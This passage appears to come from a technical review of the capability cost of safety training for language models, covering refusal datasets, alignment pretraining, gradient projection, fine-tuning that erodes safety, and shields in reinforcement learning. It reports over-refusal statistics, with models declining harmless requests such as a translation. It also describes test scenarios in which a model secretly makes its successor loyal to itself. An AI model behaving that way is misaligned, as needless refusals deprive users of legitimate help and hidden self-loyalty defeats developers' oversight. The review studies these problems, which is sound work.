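The training recipe may explain much of this loss. The safety stage used only harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to maintain the model's reasoning, and DirectRefusal repeatedly trained the model to stop reasoning after one sentence. Accuracy scores also count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they do not show how much reasoning ability the model lost.

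Huang and colleagues say their procedure simplifies how developers produce reasoning models. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. For s1.1, the safety stage took about 10 minutes on eight processors with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. DeepSeek finished training R1 with reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to such training.

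They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Their experiment cannot establish this, because another recipe might reach the same level of safety with a smaller loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own output recovered much of the lost accuracy without making the model less safe.

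### Adding safety data during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether developers can influence a model's behaviour before it becomes an assistant. During pretraining, a model learns to predict ordinary text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive or seize power. The paper hypothesises that a model learns from such text how an AI assistant is expected to behave.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. One version used this material unchanged. Another also received synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1% of its training text. A third version received stories of AI systems behaving badly, and a fourth had most discussion of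 AI filtered out.

The safety test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the training material.

The unchanged model chose the bad action in 45% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. On the other questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not merely memorised answers to particular scenarios. Filtering out discussion of AI helped less, reducing the rate to 31% on the covered scenarios and 22% on the other questions.

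All versions were then trained as assistants in the same way, including on many examples about safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unchanged model still chose the bad action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

The researchers also trained versions with the documents added late, either in the second phase (roughly the last tenth of pretraining) or in a short extra stage after pretraining. The table gives each model's percentage scores on seven capability tests, measured after the model had been trained as an assistant.

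| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added in the last tenth | Added in an extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
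| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

*Alignment Pretraining* reports an average loss of 2 to 4 points, which it describes as minor, but the losses on some benchmarks were larger. MMLU fell by 6 points in both late versions, although the paper calls it largely consistent. On PIQA, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, the model with documents added throughout scored 55%, losing about two thirds of the unchanged model's advantage over guessing. PopQA left little room for a loss because the unchanged model scored only 11%.

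The safety documents may not have caused all of these changes. Each version took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, so the researchers could not repeat the runs with different random starting points. They cannot tell how much the scores would vary by chance. The developers of the web text had also tuned it to raise scores on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding any other material might have lowered those scores. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the safety content by training another version with the same quantity of unrelated synthetic documents.

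A review described in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *EvalSafetyGap* also reports that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation, meaning leading models score so close together that small differences are hard to interpret.

Capability scores fell by far fewer points in the pretraining experiment than with DirectRefusal, but this does not prove that adding safety during pretraining reduces capability less. The experiments used different models and capability tests, and they measured different kinds of safety. A model that picks the honest action in a two-choice question might still answer a request for dangerous instructions. It might also act badly when it has tools to use, which the researchers could not test with such small models.

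The two experiments also used very different proportions of safety data. It made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added documents throughout pretraining, but all of the text in Huang and colleagues' safety stage. In the version with an extra stage, half of the added text was safety documents and half was earlier training material, and the average loss was 2 points. This is consistent with the InstructGPT results, in which ordinary text helped protect existing abilities, but neither experiment varied the proportion while keeping everything else the same.

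### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a language model refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that training models to refuse some instructions might lead them to refuse innocent ones too. Over-refusal is a separate drawback from lost capability, because the model may still be able to do what the user asks. A mathematics test cannot detect it if the model still solves equations as well as before.

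Safety tests can count an unhelpful refusal as a success. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a request for a Spanish swear word. The original s1.1 model reasons at length and finds the word, which the test labels offensive. After safety training on DirectRefusal, the model declines to translate it and the test labels the reply harmless, even though the refusal is less useful to a translator or language student.

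Over-refusal can also affect which product people choose. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safety measures made some legitimate uses harder. Competitors with fewer restrictions became more widely used, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many a model declines. They also need a rule for evasive answers, because counting only direct refusals would make the same model look more helpful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human judges to count a reply as a refusal if it sounded helpful but withheld the main information or dwelt on risks instead of answering. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) likewise counts direct and indirect refusals, using 962 prompts from the OR-Bench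 test and 214 from XSTest.

A model may decline a request for reasons other than safety training, such as not knowing the answer, so a refusal rate alone does not show what the training changed. Bai and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one only to be helpful and the other to be harmless as well, a comparison that the Safe RLHF experiment lacked. Workers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the first version, and the second remained very helpful. Bai and colleagues still found some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but their larger reward models handled both better.

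Their benchmark gains came from a different comparison, between the raw model and the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the helpfulness training could have raised those scores by more than the harmlessness training lowered them.

Products can also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to the model's training. A developer may add a filter that blocks requests before the model answers, or one that removes answers afterwards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured filter refusals and model refusals separately for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. On OR-Bench-Hard, a deliberately difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the total refusal rate of 23.6%. The rate in ordinary use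 is probably much lower, since few everyday requests resemble these prompts.

The 6.2% is a lower bound on what the model would refuse by itself. The filter stopped another 17.4% of requests, so whether the model would have refused them is unknown. Its refusal rate without the filter could be anywhere from 6.2%, if it would have answered them all, to 23.6%, if it would have refused them all. At 23.6%, switching off the filter would not help users. A developer can measure the rate by running the same prompts with the filter off. If the filter is the main cause of the refusals, adjusting it could restore the missing answers without retraining the model.

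## Training methods that protect existing abilities

A model may lose capability during safety training because of the new safety requirement or because of the training method. If a second method produces an equally safe model with higher scores, the first method caused the gap in scores. Training the reasoning model s1.1 on DirectRefusal lowered its average accuracy by nearly 31 points. Researchers have since avoided much of that kind of loss by changing the safety examples or how each example alters the model's parameters.

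### Safety examples in the model's own words

Developers often collect safety examples from a different, usually stronger, model. A model trained on these examples learns to refuse harmful requests, but it also learns to write like the other model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* attributes much of the lost reasoning ability to this change of style. Its method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), has the model restate each example's reasoning and final answer in its own words before training on them. A filter rejects any rewrite that exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them, and replaces it with the original text.

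The researchers trained s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, on three sets of about 1,000 examples. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers an average of 38.3% of the time on three safety tests.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
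| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison, because models trained on the original and rewritten examples had the same safety average. The original examples lowered reasoning by 36.7 points and the rewritten ones by 15.5, so 21.2 points of the loss came from the examples' wording. On a fourth safety test, BeaverTails, both models still gave harmful answers about 40% of the time. DGR recovered more reasoning with DirectRefusal, 30.2 points, but made the model slightly less safe, mainly against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

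A mismatch in style probably doesn't explain everything. A larger model wrote STAR-1's reasoning, yet rewriting it recovered only 3.4 points. DirectRefusal attaches the same thought to every question, and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step structure, so DGR may have helped mainly by making the examples less repetitive.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 100, 300 or 600 of DirectRefusal's original examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 to 16.4% with 600. When they kept the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments appear to include training on 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so results may vary a lot between runs.

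With the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, DGR reduced the loss in reasoning from 21.4 points to 8.3, while the average rate of safe answers fell from 97.0% to 93.9%. In one test of DGR on the smaller model using QLoRA, reasoning averaged 59.2%, slightly above its starting level, and 98.7% of answers were safe. QLoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Training on the original examples with the same settings left the model as unsafe as before, so the two sets of examples can't be compared at equal safety.

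Over-refusal also increased. After training on DirectRefusal's original examples, s1.1-7B answered only 49.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with all of them before. Training on just ten examples reduced this to 51.8% and raised the average rate of safe answers to 89.3%. After training on the full R1-ACT set, which also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests, it answered 81.2%.

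### Examples that the model writes itself

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own safety examples. An instruction before each harmful prompt tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then often reasons about the danger and declines, even where it would otherwise have complied. Harmless prompts get no such instruction. A separate moderation model, Llama-Guard-3, discards any answer it classifies as unsafe. The model trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

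The theoretical argument for this method uses the KL divergence from the model as it was before safety training. Suppose the moderation model accepts a share α of the original model's answers to some prompt. For any policy r that gives only accepted answers,

KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺),

where p is the original model and p⁺ is the original model restricted to its accepted answers. The first term comes from excluding the other answers, as with the chatbot that must never curse. The second term is zero only for p⁺ itself, so another model's answers add to the distance unless that model happens to answer exactly as p⁺ does. But the instruction to refuse also changes the model's answers. ThinkSafe's examples are therefore closer to the original than another model's only if this change is smaller than the other model's mismatch, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge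 that a smaller divergence does not by itself guarantee better reasoning.

The instruction is necessary because a model that usually complies gives few refusals to learn from. One existing procedure samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of being kept. The resulting training set is mostly prompts that the model already handled well, and Qwen3-8B became no safer when trained on such a set.

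The next table gives results for two models, in percentages. The harmful column shows the average of three tests, and the refusal column shows refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. All the training runs used LoRA, the technique QLoRA is based on.

| Safety examples | Qwen3-4B: harmful | Refusals | Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: harmful | Refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 0.8 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
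| DirectRefusal | 24.2 | 32.0 | 74.3 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 41.5 | 2.0 | 73.9 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 74.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.8 | 2.8 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe was by far the safest method in the table and raised the reasoning score by 2.7 points. On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 was safer than ThinkSafe, but it lowered the reasoning score by about three points and refused more harmless prompts.

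DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning by only 0.2 points, compared with 39.3 points for s1.1-7B in the DGR experiments, which trained all of its parameters. The models and tests differ, and DirectRefusal also improved safety less in Qwen3-4B, so the gap does not measure the effect of LoRA. It does show that the loss measured with one training recipe is a poor guide to the loss from the same safety examples with another.

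Swapping examples between two models of similar size gives better evidence that the source of the examples matters. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by only 0.5 points when it trained on examples it had written itself, but by 22.6 points when it trained on examples that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had written under the same refusal instruction.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it keeps generating new ones as the model changes. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average rose from 45.0% to 45.7% with GRPO and fell to 44.0% with ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe made the model safer and took about 3 hours, compared with 21 for GRPO. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts raised ThinkSafe's reasoning average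 to 45.5%, closing most of the gap with GRPO.

ThinkSafe relies on the model having already learned to recognise harm, which a raw pretrained model may not have done. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training examples and scored the harmfulness tests, so if it misses some kind of harm, the trained model can learn that harm from the examples and the tests will not detect it.

### Projecting the safety gradient

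Researchers can also keep the same examples and change how the model learns from them. Training measures the model's error on its examples and calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase that error fastest. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The error on general tasks has the gradient g = (3, 4), and the error on safety examples has the gradient s = (5, −10). An ordinary safety step of −0.01s changes the parameters by (−0.05, 0.10). To a first approximation, the change in each error is its gradient multiplied by the step:

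- Safety error: 5 × (−0.05) + (−10) × 0.10 = −1.25.
- General error: 3 × (−0.05) + 4 × 0.10 = +0.25.

Safety improves, but general ability gets worse. *Projection* removes the part of the safety gradient that causes the damage:

1. Divide g by its length, 5, to get the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Multiply s by u to find how far s points along it: 5 × 0.6 + (−10) × 0.8 = −5.
3. Subtract that part from s: (5, −10) − (−5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, −6).
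4. Take a step of −0.01 times the result, which is (−0.08, 0.06).

The general error changes by 3 × (−0.08) + 4 × 0.06 = 0, and the safety error by 5 × (−0.08) + (−10) × 0.06 = −1.00. Protecting general ability reduced the safety improvement from this update by a fifth. If s had pointed in exactly the same direction as u or the opposite direction, step 3 would have left nothing, and the model would have learned nothing about safety from this update.

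*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies this calculation to full-sized language models. Its method, OGPSA, estimates one general gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones, and removes both directions from the safety gradient. The researchers tested it on two models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

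| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Ordinary training | With projection | Llama3.1-8B before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
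| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

On Qwen, projection recovered nearly all of the 12 points lost on IFEval at about the same level of safety, so the ordinary update rule had caused that loss. It did not help with MMLU, which fell by another 1.5 points. On Llama, it recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, but the model was less safe than after ordinary training, particularly on WildChat.

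*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports an average gain across ten tests, calculated as the mean percentage change from each test's original score. On Qwen, projection raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7%. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points because its original score was only 3.3%, so the small difference between 0.5% without projection and 3.0% with it is a large percentage change. The paper recommends looking at the individual scores.

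Projection protects only the abilities that the developer selects. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA when the projection used only the helpfulness gradient, and 3.2% when it used only the truthfulness gradient. The general gradients also change as the model learns. Recalculating them every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.4%, while calculating them once at the start gave 1.5%, about the same as no projection. Even with fresh gradients, the guarantee is approximate and applies only to small steps. Fine-tuning with OGPSA took just under three hours, compared with just under two for ordinary fine-tuning and about four for fine-tuning with general examples mixed in.

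### Capability as the constraint

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

minimise the safety error, subject to general performance ≥ original performance − ε.

This swaps the objective and the constraint in Safe RLHF, which maximised helpfulness under a limit on harm. A developer can choose ε, the capability they are willing to give up, but this formulation sets no minimum level of safety. With ε = 0, the original model meets the constraint however unsafe it is.

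NSPO, a method from Niu and colleagues, protects each layer's output on ordinary text. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. Niu and colleagues run general text through the original model and record the inputs, K, to each layer. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, the layer's output on that text stays the same, because (W + Δ)K = WK. The set of such updates is called the *null space*.

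To find the null space, NSPO calculates the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are directions in the space of inputs, and keeps those with eigenvalues no higher than 0.0005. The recorded inputs have almost no component in these directions. NSPO then projects the safety gradient onto them. In a layer with two inputs whose recorded values were all multiples of (3, 4), a gradient of (5, −10) would again become (8, −6).

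Apart from the small error that the cut-off allows, this protection is exact for the recorded text and does not weaken as steps accumulate. It may not cover other text, which can use directions that the recorded text did not. NSPO also drops the usual KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues argue pulls the model back towards an unsafe reference policy. They prove that, at some step size, the projected step does not increase the safety error, which is weaker than proving that the trained model will be safe.

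NSPO reportedly achieved better safety than existing methods on seven tests, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. It needed only 40% of the examples in a public safety dataset. However, some of the methods it was compared with were weak. Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models trained, gave harmful answers to only 7.5% of HarmBench prompts before any further training, but to 41.3% after training with the study's version of Safe RLHF.

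### Projecting only when gradients conflict

Projection removes a useful part of the step when the safety and general gradients agree. If the safety gradient in the two-parameter example were (11, −2), an ordinary step would lower the safety error by 1.25 and the general error by 0.25. Projection would again give (8, −6), which lowers the safety error by only 1.00 and leaves the general error unchanged. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for reasoning tasks.

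SAVeR² is a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models. Another language model, GPT-4o, scores each response to a harmful prompt on four criteria:

- The reasoning assesses whether the request is safe.
- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material.
- The answer is consistent with the reasoning.
- The refusal offers something useful, such as a safe alternative.

The model practises mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks at the same time. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as

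max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after).

As in Safe RLHF, gains from other training can hide a loss from safety training. Suppose reasoning practice alone would raise a score from 65 to 70, but reasoning practice with safety training raises it only to 66. The tax is then zero because the score did not fall, even though it is 4 points lower than it would have been without safety training.

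The tax is provably at most (L/2) × Σ(learning rate × gradient length)². The sum runs over all training steps, the gradient is the combined one for safety and reasoning, and L measures how quickly the reasoning gradient can change. If a developer halves the learning rate and takes twice as many steps with gradients of the same length, the bound halves. L is hard to know for a large network, so the bound does not predict the actual tax.

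SAVeR² also favours the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but the excluded examples represent the abilities that the safety update is most likely to harm, so projection may not protect those abilities.

On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average reasoning score fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Average reasoning scores rose slightly on models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. However, the 7B model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU, although Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. Projection accounted for only part of the result. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500, a difference of about 12 problems,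 and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench.

Over-refusal was a much larger problem. The 7B model with these scores refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, the rate fell to 22.3%, but average safety on two tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

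### How later training can undo safety

Developers often fine-tune a safe model for a particular job, and this can weaken its safety even when the new examples are harmless. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the model can become unsafe even if the new gradient at first avoids the parameter directions that safety depends on, because the gradient changes as the parameters move.

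Suppose a model has parameters x and y, both starting at zero. Its safety error is 50y², and its error on the new task is −x + 0.2xy. At the start, the task gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and doesn't affect safety. Once x is above zero, the gradient in the y direction is 0.2x, which pushes y below zero. After a training time t, x is approximately t and y is approximately −0.1t², so the safety error is about 0.5t⁴. Doubling the training time from t = 0.5 to t = 1 therefore makes the safety error about 16 times as large, raising it from 0.03 to 0.5.

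Springer and colleagues prove that the damage to safety early in training grows at least this fast under three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a few directions, the new task's gradient must almost entirely avoid those directions at first, and the curvature of the task error must bend the path of training towards them, as the term 0.2xy does in the example. Their main proof also assumes that the original model behaves exactly as its designers want on safety prompts, although they say a weaker assumption is enough.

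The damage they call inevitable is inevitable only where these conditions hold. The theorem also describes ordinary training with no projection. If a developer removed the y component from every step, y would stay at zero and the model in the example would remain safe. Repeated projection can still fail if the directions that matter for safety change during training, which is a reason to recalculate them, as OGPSA does with the directions that matter for general abilities.

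In one experiment, Springer and colleagues used 100 safe responses to estimate how strongly safety depends on different directions. A few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. But if each response contributed one gradient, the estimate could include at most 100 important directions, even if safety depended on thousands.

In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and rated the models' answers to harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all parameters on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's rating from 1.24 to 3.42, but LLaMA-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. LLaMA's rating did not rise when the researchers used LoRA on the same problems.

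Springer and colleagues also measured how much each fine-tuning run had moved the parameters along the safety-sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but the separation was not clear with LoRA. The score does not show whether curvature caused the movement, and they could not measure the curvature effect itself because the calculation required too much compute.

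The evidence that harmless fine-tuning can damage safety is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Whether or not the explanation is right, the results of safety tests run before the fine-tuning no longer apply to the model. The developer has to test it again, or keep its parameters within a region where someone has proved that the safety property holds.

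## Specifying the permitted set: actions, outputs and parameters

To keep a model inside a safe region, a developer must first define that region as a set of permitted actions, network outputs or parameter values. Blocking actions requires a model of how the environment responds to them. Correcting outputs requires a formula for the allowed ones, and restricting parameters requires a list of the situations in which a wrong choice is dangerous.

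### How a shield blocks actions

A shield checks an agent's actions and lets only safe ones through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes shields from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible by opening and closing an inflow valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the outflow varies between 0 and 1 litre a second. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

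The shield has to act well before the tank overflows. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres while nobody was using water, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second would bring the level to 100. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

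Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits automatically by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the environment:

1. Combine the rule and the model into one game. In each turn the environment does anything the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
2. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if the environment has a move after which every possible action leads to a lost state. Repeat until no more states qualify.
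4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that do not lead to a lost state.

During training, the shield can give the agent a *mask*, a list of the actions it may choose from. If an agent would choose three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first, the agent chooses the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Alternatively, the shield can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. This also works for an agent that is already trained. However, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe choice, so the shield has to stay on after training.

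Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks the rule if the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could lead to a violation afterwards, so no shield with the same guarantee for that rule and model could be less restrictive. The guarantee no longer applies if the environment behaves in a way the model rules out. For example, if a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow from 93 litres even though the shield was working as designed.

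### What shields do to performance

In the 2017 experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones on every task, and usually learned faster. In the water tank task, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface without changing the agent's performance. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

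A shield can speed up learning because the agent doesn't waste attempts on failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a maze with hidden traps. An agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it discovered the exit reward much earlier in training.

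In a 2017 experiment on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the design of the shield affected which path agents learned. They found the best path only when they ranked three actions, the shield carried out the first safe one, and they received no penalty for unsafe suggestions. Agents that suggested only one action, or received penalties, settled on a worse path.

The shields for the grid tasks came from exact models, which are rarely available for larger problems. The number of situations to analyse grows exponentially with the size of the environment, so developers simplify their models. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an imprecise model can make a shield so restrictive that the agent cannot explore properly or find its best policy. For example, if a simplified map treats a safe doorway and a nearby hazard as one location,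 the shield blocks both, and the agent will never reach a goal that lies beyond the doorway.

Könighofer and colleagues propose doing the analysis while the agent is running. Between decisions, their shield calculates the risk of the next available actions, looking a limited number of steps ahead. This avoids analysing situations that never arise, but the agent may have to wait for the calculation, and it can still enter a state where every action leads to danger a few steps later.

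In a random environment, a shield can be too strict even when it is built from an exact model. Suppose the only route to a goal crosses an icy tile beside lava, and the agent has a 10% chance of slipping in. A shield that allows no risk makes the goal unreachable. If the shield allows a 10% risk, the agent reaches the goal 90% of the time and falls into the lava 10% of the time. The safety rule itself causes this loss of capability, so a more accurate model would not reduce it.

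*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) tests shields with explicit risk limits in MiniGrid, a library of simple grid tasks. The software calculates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If every available action is over the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

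In one task, the agent crossed slippery ground beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction the tile sloped. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept it some distance from the lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other task, an opponent patrolled the grid. With a shield threshold of zero, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low.

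These results, averaged over five runs, support the earlier finding that shields can help performance. But Pranger and Könighofer designed the tasks to demonstrate their own software, which analyses every state one by one and so works only for small environments. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so the small risks it allows can add up to a large one over many steps.

A shield also does not lead an agent to its goal. In Evade, one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to escape from a faster robot. A random policy reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so it still rarely found the reward. The shield seldom restricted the agent's choices in this task and barely improved the trained agent.

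### Taking the shield away

Developers may want to remove a shield after training if it is too cautious or too slow. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks in which the agent could see only part of its surroundings. In some runs they removed the shield after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The table gives the average number of safety violations per task, with at most one counted per episode.

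| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that started with a shield were safer than those that never had one, especially when the shield was removed gradually. But in most of Könighofer and colleagues' experiments with a two-player version of Snake, policies learned with a shield were less safe without it than policies learned with no shield, even when the agent had been penalised for every blocked action.

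The difference may arise because Carr and colleagues' agents kept training after the shield was removed, so they could learn from their own mistakes. An agent that loses its shield only when training ends has had no such practice. A developer who plans to remove a shield therefore has to test the agent without it, because tests with the shield on measure the agent and shield together.

### A shield with a risk budget

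A conventional shield checks each action separately, but many safety limits apply to average cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with two actions and an average cost limit of 0.5. The best policy takes each action half the time, earning an average reward of 0.5 at an average cost of 0.5. A conventional shield would always block the higher-cost action, so the agent could never learn this policy.

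Their method, ProSh, gives the agent a budget for future cost. A separate network, called the *cost critic*, estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action. The agent proposes a set of probabilities for its actions and divides the budget between them. If the proposal would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action that the critic considers safest. Without discounting of future costs, the probability of taking the safest action instead is

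λ = (proposed cost − budget) / (proposed cost − lowest cost).

If the agent's proposal has a cost of 0.8, the safest action has a cost of 0.2 and the budget is 0.5, then λ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The agent follows its proposal half the time and takes the safest action the other half, so the average cost is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

ProSh does not need a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's error is at most Δ, the average discounted cost exceeds the starting budget by no more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which future costs shrink at each step. With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 20. This is a worst case, but even a fairly accurate critic may give only a weak guarantee over a long task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield preserves the best achievable reward, up to the critic's error, but only for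 environments without randomness.

The ProSh paper compared its method with five others on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. On Half Cheetah, where a two-legged robot had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the allowed level of safety violations throughout training. It also got more reward than three of the other methods, including the widely used CPO and FOCOPS. On Point Goal, where a simple robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, ProSh stayed below the allowed level of violations on average, though not in every run. It got less reward than CPO and FOCOPS, which both exceeded that level. The only method that stayed fully within it on this task got almost no reward.

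### Correcting the output in the network's last layer

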